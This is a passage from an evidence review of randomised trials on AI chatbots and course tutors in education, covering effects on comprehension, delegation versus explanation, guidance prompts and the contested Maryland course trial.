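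Joshi and Vogel conclude that the amount of AI involvement had no measurable effect on comprehension. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because it had 32 participants and their scores clustered near the top of a six-point scale. The one near-significant difference was unfavorable to the summaries. But the researchers also found no significant differences in further versions with a 24-hour gap before the test, and with graduate-level documents and a 12-point scale. AI summaries therefore seem unlikely to reduce comprehension by a large amount, at least for adults who have to pick out the passages themselves.

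Their two smaller experiments compared software designs. In one, 26 readers asked questions in a chat window or in the margin. Comprehension, reading time and workload did not differ significantly, though most readers preferred the margin. In the other, 30 readers either chose which passages the AI should summarise or pressed a button and let it choose. Choosing the passages themselves took 39 seconds longer and more effort (35 against 14 out of 100), and comprehension again did not differ significantly. None of the experiments included people who simply read, so the results only compare ways of making notes with each other and don't show whether any of them is better than reading alone.

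### Study guides and summaries

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, compared AI-generated study guides with simple re-reading. In the study, 273 psychology undergraduates read six science passages of about 900 words, spending five minutes on each. They then had another five minutes per passage. A third of the students read it again. Another third had the passage alongside an outline study guide that Klopukh had generated with ChatGPT-4o in March 2025. The rest had the same guide with 20 gaps to fill from drop-down lists. All of them took an unaided test the same day, with 13 questions on each passage.

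Neither guide raised scores on memory or inference questions. Klopukh reports the effects in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 equals at most 2.5 percentage points. By that conversion, students with the plain guide scored up to 3 points lower than students who re-read, with a 95 percent range from about 8 points lower to 1 point higher. For the guide with gaps, the estimate was half a point lower, with a range from 5 points lower to 4 higher. This null result is much more informative than most because it rules out all but a very small benefit from the plain guide.

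The gaps did help with the two memory questions per passage whose answers the students had filled in. These students did better on those questions than students with the plain guide, but the evidence that they did better than students who re-read was weak. They also predicted their marks more accurately. After the second round, students who had re-read expected marks about 11 points higher than they got, and students with the plain guide about 15 points higher. For students with the gaps, the difference stayed at 6 points. Being unsure of a word they have chosen presumably reminds students what they don't know.

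Students enjoyed both guides more than re-reading and felt more engaged with them. Such ratings track learning poorly elsewhere, so they are little reason to hand out the guides, but the guides did no detectable harm either. The guides were also unlikely to replace reading, since every student had already read the whole passage and could still see it. A student who opens the summary first and never reads the text may fare worse, but Klopukh's experiment didn't test this.

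### Open-book answers about a research paper

Some software helps students find things in a text but leaves the reading to them. *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links* (Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reading scientific papers in which AI models, mainly GPT-5, link the parts of each figure to the sentences that discuss them. When a student clicks a dot on a figure, the tool shows a short AI-written description of that part and links to related passages.

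The final comparison took place after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and involved 18 computing students at the University of Pennsylvania, nine with the links and nine without. They had 25 minutes to read a research paper and answer ten short questions with the paper open. Two markers scored each answer from 0 to 2. Students with the links gave more correct and complete answers. But 18 students are too few for a precise estimate, and the reported p-value of 0.00003 overstates the evidence because the calculation treats about 175 answers as if each came from a different person.

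Time per answer did not differ significantly (p = 0.32), and neither did any of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings. Hwang and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, but these did not show that time or workload was the same in both groups. The links may still have increased or reduced readers' time or effort.

The larger issue is that the quiz measured how well students performed with the assistant's help. One question depended on a detail in an appendix figure, 62 paragraphs away from where most students started looking. Only one of the 18 students got full marks on it, and that student spotted the detail in an AI-written description and submitted the answer at once. This shows that the tool helped the student find information, but it is very little evidence of what the student understood. Hwang and colleagues also switched off the browser's search function for both groups, so the control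 students had to scroll for words they could normally have found in seconds.

In another experiment, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 104 people worked on five reading problems from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then did three more without it. Another 97 people did all eight problems alone. The paper presents the results as further support for the harm in its title. But the last three problems were new to everyone, so they measure how well people tackle a fresh problem after getting help with others, not how well they understood a text they had studied with the assistant. The control group had also had more unaided practice by then, because they had done the first five problems alone.

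### Clarification or replacement?

A chatbot beat plain reading in the Berlin experiment and lost to notes in the English one. Both results would make sense if studying with a chatbot is better than reading alone and worse than writing notes. The Berlin experiment banned notes, so the chatbot could only replace reading, and students still read enough to come out ahead. In the English schools, the chatbot could replace note-taking, a more valuable activity, and many students pasted its words instead of finding their own. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the studies also differ in the students' ages, the model and the delay before the test. The delay matters in particular because the Berlin students took their test straight after studying, and their lead might not have lasted three days.

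The act of asking questions, rather than the clarification students received, could also explain the Berlin gain. To ask a question, a student has to notice what is unclear and put it into words, and that alone may help, whatever the assistant replies. On the other hand, the study guides summarised the passages competently but not in response to students' questions, and they added nothing to a second reading. An explanation may therefore be useful only when it answers a question the reader has. However, the Berlin students also had longer with their text, and their control group had 25 minutes to re-read it as much as they liked.

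Assistants that ask the reader questions avoid some of the risk of replacing the reader's own thinking. Joshi and Vogel cite ChatPRCS, a system that raised both mental load and comprehension by generating practice questions about a text. In their own experiment, readers liked summaries with gaps most and writing notes without AI least. If students will accept only limited effort, filling in gaps may work better than a blank notepad that they fill by pasting.

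These findings all come from short sessions in which students knew they were taking part in a study. In the reading sessions that Fu and Hiniker collected, undergraduates became more passive over several weeks. A student who reads for six minutes in a laboratory before asking anything may not do so late in the term, when other deadlines are close.

### Difficult texts, poems and second languages

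An assistant's explanations should help most where the reader struggles, and most of these texts were not very hard. Fischer and colleagues chose a textbook known for its clarity to limit how much the assistant could add by explaining things better. Some pupils in the English schools said they didn't know what to ask. The results might be quite different with a dense philosophy article.

Understanding of humanities texts is also hard to test because there may be no agreed answer. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 American adults recruited through Prolific each interpreted three poems, with zero, one or several AI interpretations to read. About half of the participants had taken a college humanities course. Those in the AI groups already had a model's interpretation of each poem, so a better answer would not necessarily mean that they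 had become better readers. To test that, researchers would need to have them interpret a new poem without AI.

Studies of reading software and notes include almost no second-language readers, who could gain the most from an assistant that explains difficult words and sentences. Sixteen of the 18 students at Pennsylvania described themselves as native readers of English, and only five of the 344 pupils in England reported a first language other than English without also being bilingual. The Berlin study may be an exception, because Fischer and colleagues cite an English edition of their textbook. If the students read it in English, many were reading a foreign language, and part of the 0.34 SD effect could have come from help with the English rather than the economics.

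## Does it matter how students use the assistant?

Students can ask an assistant to explain a text or other material and then do the work themselves (explanation), or they can have it do some or all of the work (delegation). If students learn from explanation but not from delegation, the average effect of access combines gains and losses. Two trials of the same assistant could then have different results just because their students used it differently.

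Some researchers let students use the assistant as they like, then group them by how they used it. Others randomly assign some students to receive advice on how to use it.

### What access to ChatGPT changed at Middlebury

In the Middlebury experiment, run in spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes recorded in unusual detail how students used a general chatbot and what they learned. Students had 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay, with or without ChatGPT. They earned a lottery ticket for each correct test answer and each point their essay scored for quality, out of ten, and 30 tickets won $100 each.

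Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 0.28 SD on the unaided test straight afterwards (p = 0.021) and by 0.21 SD a week later. The later gain narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.068), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.44 SD. The drop between the two tests could easily be chance (p = 0.32), so there is no clear evidence that the gain faded. The session alone raised the control group's scores by 1.02 SD, so access added roughly a quarter to what students learned without it. The estimates for access include students who had it but never opened ChatGPT. The estimated effect on those who used ChatGPT because they were allowed to is larger, at 0.41 SD on the first test.

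Cheating accounts for some of the first gain. Excluding the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces it to 0.15 SD, while excluding those whom proctors caught reduces it only to 0.24 SD. Both figures may be biased, because dropping students after they were randomly assigned undoes the randomization. If the rule-breakers were also strong students, excluding them removes some of the AI group's best members and makes 0.15 SD too low. That figure could still be too high if other students cheated without admitting it.

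The first essay measures assisted performance. Graders rated the essays of students with access 0.34 SD higher, but an AI detector also attributed 29 percent of their text to AI, against 7 percent in the control group. On the unaided essay a week later, the students who had been given access scored 0.24 SD higher (p = 0.083). In the first essay, access improved organisation most (by 0.31 SD), and ChatGPT readily supplies a tidy structure. In the second, the advantage in organisation shrank to 0.15 SD, and the largest advantage was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD). Although all these estimates are noisy, the pattern suggests that students retained some of the content but not the structure.

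Access also slightly changed how students spent their time. Both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes. Students with access reported spending 48 percent of the time on writing and 49 percent on reading and searching, compared with 53 and 44 percent in the control group. They therefore read and searched for about a minute and a half longer. Even if the control group's whole gain of 1.02 SD came from its roughly 15 minutes of reading and searching, another minute and a half at the same rate would add only about 0.1 SD. Most of the 0.28 SD must have come from elsewhere, probably from learning more in each minute and, on the first test, from some cheating.

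### Why delegation could cancel the benefit

Contractor and Reyes built a model to explain these results. In it, a student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both add to the student's knowledge, which improves the essay, and writing also improves the essay directly. The student values both knowledge and essay quality, and finds each extra unit of effort harder than the one before.

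Students who use ChatGPT to explain things learn more from the same amount of research, which also gives them a reason to do more of it. If ChatGPT writes the essay, they have less reason to write or read, because neither their own writing nor what they learn will improve what they hand in.

To compare these forces, suppose, as in Contractor and Reyes's illustration, that a unit of knowledge and a unit of essay quality are each worth 1 to the student, and that each unit of effort produces one unit of knowledge. Students keep working until the burden of another unit of effort would exceed its benefit. In this example, they do 2 units of an activity worth 2 per unit, 3 units of one worth 3, and so on.

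Without AI, a unit of research is worth 2 (1 for the knowledge and 1 for the better essay), so the student does 2 units. A unit of writing is worth 3, because it also improves the essay directly. Now suppose ChatGPT's explanations double the knowledge from each unit of research.

| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| ChatGPT explains, student writes | 4 | 3 | 11 |
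| ChatGPT writes, explains nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT explains and writes | 2 | 1 | 5 |

With these weights, explanations have to double the value of research just to bring a delegating student back to where they would have been without AI. Other weights would move the break-even point, so the exact numbers don't matter. The useful part is the reasoning about motives. Students who care more about learning will delegate less, and some students will hand in an AI essay that is worse than their own because it saves effort.

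The model fits the Middlebury averages, but this is weak evidence for the model because Contractor and Reyes built it to fit them. It also treats delegation as all or nothing and assumes that students learn nothing from an essay ChatGPT wrote. A student who reads such an essay closely enough to edit it may well learn something, and editing was the one writing activity on which students with access spent more time. A better test is whether students who delegate lose their advantage once ChatGPT is gone, as the model predicts.

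### Students who chose to delegate

To check that prediction, a research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the users by whether ChatGPT had worked with them, done the work for them, or both. The table compares each group with the control group.

| | Explanation only | Both | Delegation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 46 | 20 | 7 |
| Test, same day | +0.34 SD | +0.58 SD | +0.29 SD |
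| Test, a week later | +0.24 SD | +0.28 SD | −0.24 SD |
| Essay written with access to AI | +0.09 SD | +0.89 SD | +1.50 SD |
| Unaided essay, a week later | +0.23 SD | +0.25 SD | −0.14 SD |

The model predicts this pattern, but only seven students delegated everything. Their result on the later test has a 95 percent range from about −1.0 to 0.5 SD, so the effect could be anything from serious harm to a large benefit. The fall in their essay ratings is statistically significant but is weak evidence about learning. The detector attributed 86 percent of their first essays to AI, so the fall mostly reflects the difference between ChatGPT's writing and the students' own.

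It is unclear which students were delegating. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same logs, it put 18 students in the delegation group instead of seven. One conversation they print as an example of explanation shows why students are hard to classify. The student asked about the main technical challenges of CRISPR, then "which challenge is most important to address first", then about promising ways to overcome it. One of the essay assignments on CRISPR asked for exactly these things in the same order. If the student had that assignment, ChatGPT supplied most of the analysis even though the student did the writing.

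The more basic problem is that students chose how to use ChatGPT. The seven delegators had answered 43 percent of the questions correctly before the session, against 27 percent for the students who only asked for explanations, so the groups differed from the start. The delegators also spent about a third less time on reading and searching. ChatGPT may have made that work seem pointless to them, as in the model, or they may have been in a hurry that day and would have remembered little even without it.

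The 20 students who used ChatGPT both for explanations and to do some of the writing had the highest scores on the first test, and did about as well as the explanation group a week later. With so few students, this is only a hint that delegating some of the writing doesn't do much harm when students also use ChatGPT for explanations.

### Advice by email in Chile

Gallegos avoided self-selection by assigning the advice at random. Students must take his econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and pass it to enter the master's stage of their degree. The course assistant ran inside the free version of ChatGPT, though Gallegos doesn't say which model it used. Emails that only encouraged students to use the assistant had no detectable effect on the midterm.

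In late November 2025, Gallegos drew lots again, and about half the students received three emails in the two days before the final exam. Each contained a text to paste into the assistant:

- The first told it to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer, ask three diagnostic questions and leave each next step to the student.
- The second asked for five exam-style questions without solutions, followed by corrections of the student's answers.
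- The third had it solve an exercise and then look for possible mistakes in its own solution.

The resulting gain on the final exam was 0.22 SD (the abstract gives 0.21), or 3.5 points out of 100, among the 289 students analysed. The pass rate rose from 65 to 77 percent. The exam was on paper, so students presumably took it without AI. Gallegos could separate scores by question type for the 194 business students. Among them, the emails raised scores by about 0.40 SD on open questions but only 0.06 SD on multiple-choice questions, which makes sense if students had been practising solving problems step by step.

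This was a real course with real stakes, and the gain is substantial for three emails. The evidence that the advice helped is decent, but the paper's title, *Guidance Over Adoption*, makes the stronger claim that advice works where encouragement doesn't. Both sets of emails raised use of the assistant by 11 percentage points, so extra use alone probably doesn't explain the better result in the second trial. However, the difference between the two effects is 0.17 SD, with a 95 percent range of very roughly −0.13 to 0.47, which includes zero. The two trials also involved different exams, and students had more reason to work for the final. The evidence that advice helped more than encouragement is therefore weak.

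It is also unclear how the emails worked. In the control group, 62 percent of students already said they used the assistant largely as a tutor, and the emails raised that share only to 73 percent. If the whole effect had come from these additional students, each would have had to gain about 2 SD, which is implausible. Students who were already using the assistant as a tutor may have started using it better.

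Some students may also have benefited without opening the assistant. The emails came from the course coordinators, and the text they gave students to paste into the assistant named topics, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions, probit and logit. A student could take that as a hint about the exam and go back to the textbook. The control group got no matching emails like those planned in the Arizona study. Gallegos acknowledges that the emails may have changed study habits directly, and treats his result as the effect of the whole intervention.

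The measured effect was probably too small because about a third of the control students said they had seen the advice, often because a classmate passed it on. Gallegos estimates that seeing the advice raised scores by 0.39 SD among students who saw it because of the emails.

### A fixed list of questions

Students who get advice by email can choose whether to follow it. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, tested a stricter form of guidance at Michigan Technological University. They recruited undergraduates who had never studied construction management and had them all read the same introductory slides online. One group then kept reviewing the slides, another asked an AI assistant whatever they liked, and a third used the same assistant but had to ask it five set questions about each topic. The assistant drew its answers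 from the course materials. The paper does not identify the language model or give the study's dates.

The five questions asked for a short explanation of the concept, its most important points, a real-world example, a concept students often confuse with it, and the main misconception about it.

| Average score | Slides only | Free use | Five set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 33 | 33 | 29 |
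| Multiple choice (out of 9) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Open questions (out of 18) | 9.7 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Total (out of 27) | 15.4 | 15.7 | 18.9 |

Contractor and Reyes class the final test as unaided and convert the totals to gains of 0.86 SD for the set questions and 0.09 SD for free use, both relative to the slides. The first gain would be remarkable if it held up, but with about 30 students per group, its 95 percent range runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4 SD. The result for free use is just as imprecise and doesn't rule out a gain as large as the one at Middlebury.

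Hou and colleagues conclude that guidance improves explanation and reasoning but has little effect on recall, because the differences in multiple-choice scores weren't significant (p = 0.099). But the guided group also scored highest on these questions, 0.35 SD above the slides group. A larger trial might well have found an effect on both kinds of question.

The exclusions are a bigger worry. Hou and colleagues dropped 24 of the 119 students they had recruited because their answers were incomplete. This removed 27 percent of the slides group, 22 percent of the guided group and 11 percent of the free-use group. If weaker students were more likely to give up on a dull or laborious task, the slides and guided groups would have kept their better students, while the free-use group kept nearly everyone. That could make guided use look better than free use, though it wouldn't explain why guided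 use also beat the slides. The paper also reports that review time was the same in every condition, but later that time spent varied, and it doesn't give the minutes. Following five steps per topic may simply have kept the guided group at the task for longer, which could explain its lead.

Hou and colleagues base the five questions on a theory that people learn by selecting, organising and connecting ideas for themselves, but the questions have the assistant do most of this. It picks out the key points, ranks them and finds the example, and the student reads the result. The student does far less than in the Chilean emails, where the assistant asked the questions and the student had to answer. A simpler explanation is that beginners don't know what to ask. A student new to a concept may not realise that people often confuse it with another one, and a list of good questions solves that problem.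 The final test could also have rewarded the points the questions brought up.

### Trials in which guidance brought no gain

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, ran the Nottingham trial, in which students practised Esperanto with ChatGPT, with ChatGPT and brief written guidance, or with neither. On the unaided 15-question exam, which paid for performance, the guided students scored 0.16 SD lower than those with unrestricted ChatGPT. If the 572 students were split about equally between the three groups, the 95 percent range for this difference is roughly −0.36 to 0.04 SD. That range all but rules out a benefit like the one in Chile, at least for this task and this guidance.

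According to the chat records, students who pasted practice questions into ChatGPT attempted more of them but did worse on the exam. This fits the expected harm from delegation, but pasting may instead be a sign of students who would have done badly anyway. Contractor and Reyes report that the written guidance reduced pasting, yet exam scores didn't rise, and they should have if pasting were a major cause of the low scores. Franco and colleagues report that women with high grades pasted the least and performed best, and that they also appeared to gain the most from guided access. Good students may simply use the chatbot in sensible ways.

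*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in an introductory programming course, points in a similar direction. It compared four brief ways of teaching students to write prompts that ask for help with learning instead of for solutions. All four raised the share of such prompts, by 8 to 51 percentage points, and the improvement was still there six weeks later. Final exam scores didn't differ between the conditions, so students who had learned far more about prompting than others gained no visible advantage in the exam. The comparison couldn't detect a benefit common to all four approaches.

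*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments with German university students learning to program in Python. Some students could use ChatGPT while practising, and everyone then took an unaided test of 20 questions. Lehmann and colleagues found no overall effect on learning, but their exploratory analyses suggest that this average hides two opposite effects. Students who had ChatGPT generate solutions covered more topics but understood each of them less well, whereas those who asked for explanations understood more. The first group resembles the Nottingham students who pasted in questions, got through more of them and learned less. As at Middlebury, though, students had chosen what to ask for.

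"No effect" also describes the averages poorly. Contractor and Reyes estimate them at 0.25 SD with 107 students and 0.42 SD with 69. Neither estimate is significant alone, but together they suggest a gain of about 0.3 SD, similar to Middlebury's. In the experiment with the smaller estimate, an unintended restriction prevented students from copying and pasting. If pasting were harmful, we would expect that experiment to show the larger gain, but the samples are too small to draw a firm conclusion.

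### Why the trials disagree

| | Form of guidance | Setting | Guided use compared with free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Five compulsory questions per topic | One online session | +0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | Three emails with texts to paste | Two days before a final exam | +0.22 SD |
| Franco and colleagues | Brief written advice | 20 minutes of practice | −0.16 SD |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four kinds of brief instruction | A programming course | No difference in exam scores between the four |

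The first three rows suggest that stronger guidance works better, but strength can't be the whole explanation. Hou and colleagues told students exactly what to type, Gallegos gave them texts that they could use or ignore, and Franco and colleagues offered only general advice. But the programming course changed students' prompts by up to 51 points without a difference in exam scores. In the Munich trial, students couldn't skip the guidance because it was part of the software, and they learned no more with the tutor than with ChatGPT.

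The task may matter more. A beginner in Esperanto has a few words and rules to learn, mostly through practice, and a chatbot can add little to that. Econometrics students have to decide which method applies and justify their choice, and a tutor's questions are good preparation for this. The gains in Chile were almost entirely on open questions, and the Michigan gains were also clearest on questions of this type. A trial that tests only short answers might therefore miss much of the effect of guidance.

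Time could also explain part of the difference. Students in Nottingham had only about 20 minutes, so conversations with ChatGPT left less time for practice questions. Students in Chile had two days and could add a session with the assistant to whatever they had planned. Gallegos didn't measure total study time, and the emails may have worked partly by increasing it. Time was also fixed at Middlebury, but ChatGPT could save students some writing, which left them slightly more time to read.

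Contractor and Reyes count six experiments that assign different ways of using the same tool, four of which favour guided use. This count slightly overstates the case for guidance, because two of the four are school trials, and in one of these guidance prevented harm but did not improve learning. In that trial, with Turkish secondary students learning mathematics, unguided GPT-4 lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD, while a version that gave hints instead of answers left them about level with the control group.

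Incentives are the hardest factor to judge, because no trial here varied them. Students in Nottingham earned money for correct answers and those in Chile needed to pass, so a complete lack of incentives can't explain the null result. But a few pounds for learning a language one will never use again is a weaker motive than a place on a master's programme. Incentives may also explain why so few Middlebury students delegated everything. They knew that a test would follow, that correct answers could win them money, and that they couldn't leave early. In an ordinary course, the essay is often the only thing that counts towards the grade, and students can use any time they save as they like. Delegation is likely to be more common there, so access to ChatGPT may produce a smaller gain than it did at Middlebury.

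## What happens when an assistant is available for a whole course?

In a whole course, unlike in a lab session, marks count towards a degree, so students have real reasons both to learn and to cut corners. The course also lasts long enough for the novelty of a tool to wear off. Students decide for themselves whether to use it, whereas staff scheduled and supervised the Harvard students' sessions with PS2 Pal. Over several months, an assistant can change habits that a lab session doesn't affect, such as emailing the instructor, posting in the course forum or rereading the slides.

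Students tend to ignore educational software they aren't required to use. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use a program as directed. Her examples are school products such as Khan Academy. At universities, the share of students who take part varies widely, from about a third for the optional assistant at Los Angeles Pacific to over 90 percent for the MBA students' assigned discussions.

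### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland built its own assistant, and its provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students. She asked Jing Liu, who directs a centre for educational data science there, to test it. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, including Rice, report on it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

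The researchers put instructors who taught the same or similar courses into small groups and randomly chose who in each group would use the assistant. Fifteen instructors added it to their course pages and 15 taught without it. The courses covered the sciences, social sciences, humanities and education. Some groups contained sections of the same course, and Liu and colleagues report results for these sections separately because they allow the closest comparison.

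The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer.

| Effect of access | Sections of the same course | All courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD | −0.29 SD |
| Course page views | −0.37 SD | Similar fall |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD | Similar fall |
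| Recorded participation | −0.90 SD | Similar fall |

These are intention-to-treat effects, and the effect on grades across all courses is significant only at p < 0.10. Recorded participation covers discussion posts, assignment submissions and quizzes on the course site.

The main outcome was the course grade, not an unaided test. Homework scores didn't improve either, and some estimates were negative. This is unusual, since students in most trials do better on work they can use an assistant for.

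First-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, lost more than twice as much in final grades as other students. Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups. Use of the assistant differed somewhat. Hispanic students were more likely to use it than white students, and students with the lowest high-school grades generally used it more than those with higher grades.

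The pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, gives the full breakdown of the 3,460 requests that students made:

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Information, explanations or solutions | 73.8% |
| Practice and test preparation | 11.3% |
| Course logistics | 7.6% |
| Other or unclear | 6.6% |
| Feedback on the student's own work | 0.7% |

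Only about 24 requests asked for feedback on something the student had tried. Liu and colleagues interpreted the pattern as mostly passive use. But the largest category combines explanations with solutions, so it doesn't distinguish students who asked why a proof works from those who asked for the proof itself.

### Could so few users have caused the loss?

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the trial paper's main claims are unsupported at best. Bartanen, an education professor, praises the trial's ambition and random assignment, but first objects that few students used the assistant. Only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used it, and about 40 percent of those users had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, and most other courses had almost none. Only two instructors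 ended the term with the tutor mode on, so the trial hardly tested tutoring.

If the assistant harmed only the 15 percent of students who opened it, those students would have to have lost an average of 1.9 SD (0.29 / 0.15) to produce the overall average loss of 0.29 SD. A loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3 percent, and many of these students had opened the assistant only once.

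The same division makes the participation result even harder to believe. If take-up was also 15 percent in sections of the same course, each user's participation would have fallen by 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 SD. In most courses that is impossible, because a student who does nothing on the course site is not 6 SD below average.

The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a summary on its website, states that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. This comparison is not fully random, because students chose whether to use the assistant. But leaving out the 15 percent who did can't shift the group's average much unless those students were very unusual. Students with weak school records used the assistant more, so the remaining non-users were probably slightly stronger than the control group, which should have raised their grades.

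So the students' own use of the assistant can't explain most of the loss. Either access affected whole classes in some other way, or the classes differed for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

### Other routes to lower grades

Liu and colleagues ask readers to consider that students also had other AI tools. According to L O L G O P, an official assistant on the course page may have made AI seem expected or permitted. Students might then have done more of their coursework with ChatGPT without opening the university's tool.

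This could have happened, but the effect would have to be large. If the assistant's presence led an extra 20 percent of students to rely on other chatbots, each of them would have had to lose about 1.5 SD. If it led an extra half of the class to do so, each would have had to lose about 0.6 SD, which is close to the largest loss in any of the university trials so far, the 0.68 SD in Barcaui's. Many students already use AI for coursework, so there are fewer whom a link on a course page could persuade to start. Asking students in both groups how much they used ChatGPT would test this explanation directly.

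Instructors may also have changed their teaching. If they expected the assistant to answer questions, they might have posted fewer announcements or run fewer online discussions, which would affect everyone in the section. Liu and colleagues' survey provides some related evidence. In sections with the assistant, users were more likely than non-users to report asking the instructor fewer questions about content and sending fewer messages. However, these students had chosen to use the assistant, and their habits can't explain lower grades among the 85 percent who didn't use it.

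The remaining possibility is that chance put more of the strict markers in the group with the assistant, which could easily happen with only 15 instructors on each side. Comparing only sections of the same course removes differences between subjects, but two instructors who teach the same syllabus can still mark very differently.

Recorded participation depends even more on the instructor. Suppose one instructor sets 20 online quizzes and discussion posts in a term, while a colleague sets 10 and does the rest on paper. If every student completes 90 percent of the online tasks, the first class averages 18 recorded actions per student and the second averages 9. A raw count would wrongly suggest that the second class was half as engaged. Instructors' direct control over recorded participation may help explain why the trial found its largest effect on that outcome.

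This explanation fits the result for first-generation students less well, because they sat in the same classes as everyone else and a strict marker lowers everyone's grades. But strict marking may lower the grades of less well-prepared students more, and differences between subgroups are usually estimated less precisely than overall averages.

Chance differences between instructors therefore seem the most likely source of most of the loss, though an effect on whole classes remains possible. The trial is weak evidence that an AI tutor harms learning, and a gain would have been equally weak evidence of a benefit. With 15 percent take-up, an assistant that raised its users' grades by 0.30 SD would have raised the class average by less than 0.05 SD, far too little for this trial to detect. The low take-up is much better established, since the usage logs record it directly.

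Liu and colleagues seem not to have published a reply to Bartanen. The abstract of their October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger loss in grades. An apparently later version, for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, also gives the 0.29 SD figure and includes "Access to" in its title. That wording is more accurate, whether or not the critique prompted it.

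Rice was cautious even before Bartanen wrote. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. The university has held off on a wider rollout and advises instructors who already use the assistant to treat it as a structured supplement to course materials and office hours.

### When instructors design the tool

The trial across 19 universities by Li and colleagues gave nearly the opposite result.

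| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's task | Add a ready-made assistant to the course page | Design AI tools for the course |
| Comparison | Other instructors of the same or similar courses | Change from earlier terms, against change in control classes |
| Main outcome | Final course grade | Supervised exams without AI |
| Effect on that outcome | −0.29 SD | +0.26 SD |
| Effect on engagement | −0.90 SD in sections of the same course | −0.05 SD |

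Before the draw, each instructor wrote a proposal that explained what the AI would do in the course and why it should help. Just allowing ChatGPT for homework didn't qualify. Most of the tools explained course content, coached students with Socratic questions or supplied practice problems. One of the more inventive tools simulated a factory owner, whom students questioned to identify a business problem before turning it into a mathematical model. The tools ran on several platforms, including one that the researchers developed with Google, so the study wasn't a test of one particular model.

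The comparison with earlier terms corrects for consistently strict marking. Suppose a class with AI averages 76 on its exam, up from 70 the year before, while a control class goes from 72 to 74. The estimated effect is the first class's 6-point gain minus the second's 2-point gain, or 4 points. An instructor who always marks harshly does so in both years, so the harshness cancels out. The comparison would not correct for an unusually easy exam in the year of the AI tool, and the instructors knew whether their class had the tool.

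Li and colleagues also report a larger gain of 0.32 SD, based on individual students' scores. Those data exclude students in the AI classes who didn't agree to share their scores, about a fifth of students in the average class. If weaker students refused more often, the AI classes would look better than they were. The estimate of 0.26 SD is safer because it uses whole-class averages that include every student. Its 95 percent range runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the benefit could be anywhere from almost none to large.

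Another reason for caution is that the learning analysis covers only 44 of the 67 classes taught during the trial, counting each term separately. The researchers dropped ten classes because students could have used AI in the exam, six because the curriculum or assessment had changed, four because of a new instructor, two because the AI plan was barely carried out and one because of a mistake in the draw. Excluding exams with possible AI use makes sense, but it was not in the registered plan. In one of the two classes where the AI plan was barely carried out, the instructor hadn't properly told students about the tools. Maryland's analysis kept every such class, but the difference matters little here because Li and colleagues got similar results from a method that kept both classes.

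The engagement measures varied from class to class and included attendance, completed homework and activity on the course site. The 95 percent range for the effect, −0.27 to 0.16 SD, excludes a fall in participation close to the size of Maryland's, so an assistant doesn't always draw students away from the rest of a course.

Li and colleagues attribute their success to instructors' knowledge of their own students. That may be right, but they never compared instructor-designed tools with a standard assistant in the same courses. Their instructors also had regular training sessions and workshops, taught mainly applied science and mathematics, and had committed in writing to a plan. Any of these could have contributed to the gain. Maryland's estimate may also be mostly noise. A commitment to use the tool in class seems especially important, because little happened at Maryland, where instructors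 only had to switch one on.

### No difference in the marketing course

*Interact more, learn more?* reports a randomised trial in an introductory marketing course. Some students had an AI tutor that retrieved answers from course materials, and the control group had ordinary teaching. The groups did not differ significantly in their interest in the course, their confidence that they could succeed in it or their performance. Among students with the tutor, frequent users did no better than infrequent users. Use was higher among students in face-to-face classes than among online students, and higher among students without a job than among those who worked. This is some evidence that round-the-clock availability was not the tutor's main attraction, although students with jobs may have been too short of time for anything optional.

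In a semester-long trial with about 450 undergraduates, an AI tutor similarly had no significant effect on interest, confidence, engagement or achievement. The journal version is *AI chatbots in higher education* (2026), by Andrew Thoeni and Luke Fryer. According to an earlier version, *AI Tutors in Higher Education*, students took tests and surveys before and after the course, some in person and others online. If the researchers assigned students individually and in equal numbers, the margin of error for achievement was just under 0.2 SD in either direction. A gain as large as the one across 19 universities would then be unlikely in these courses, but a smaller one would still be possible.

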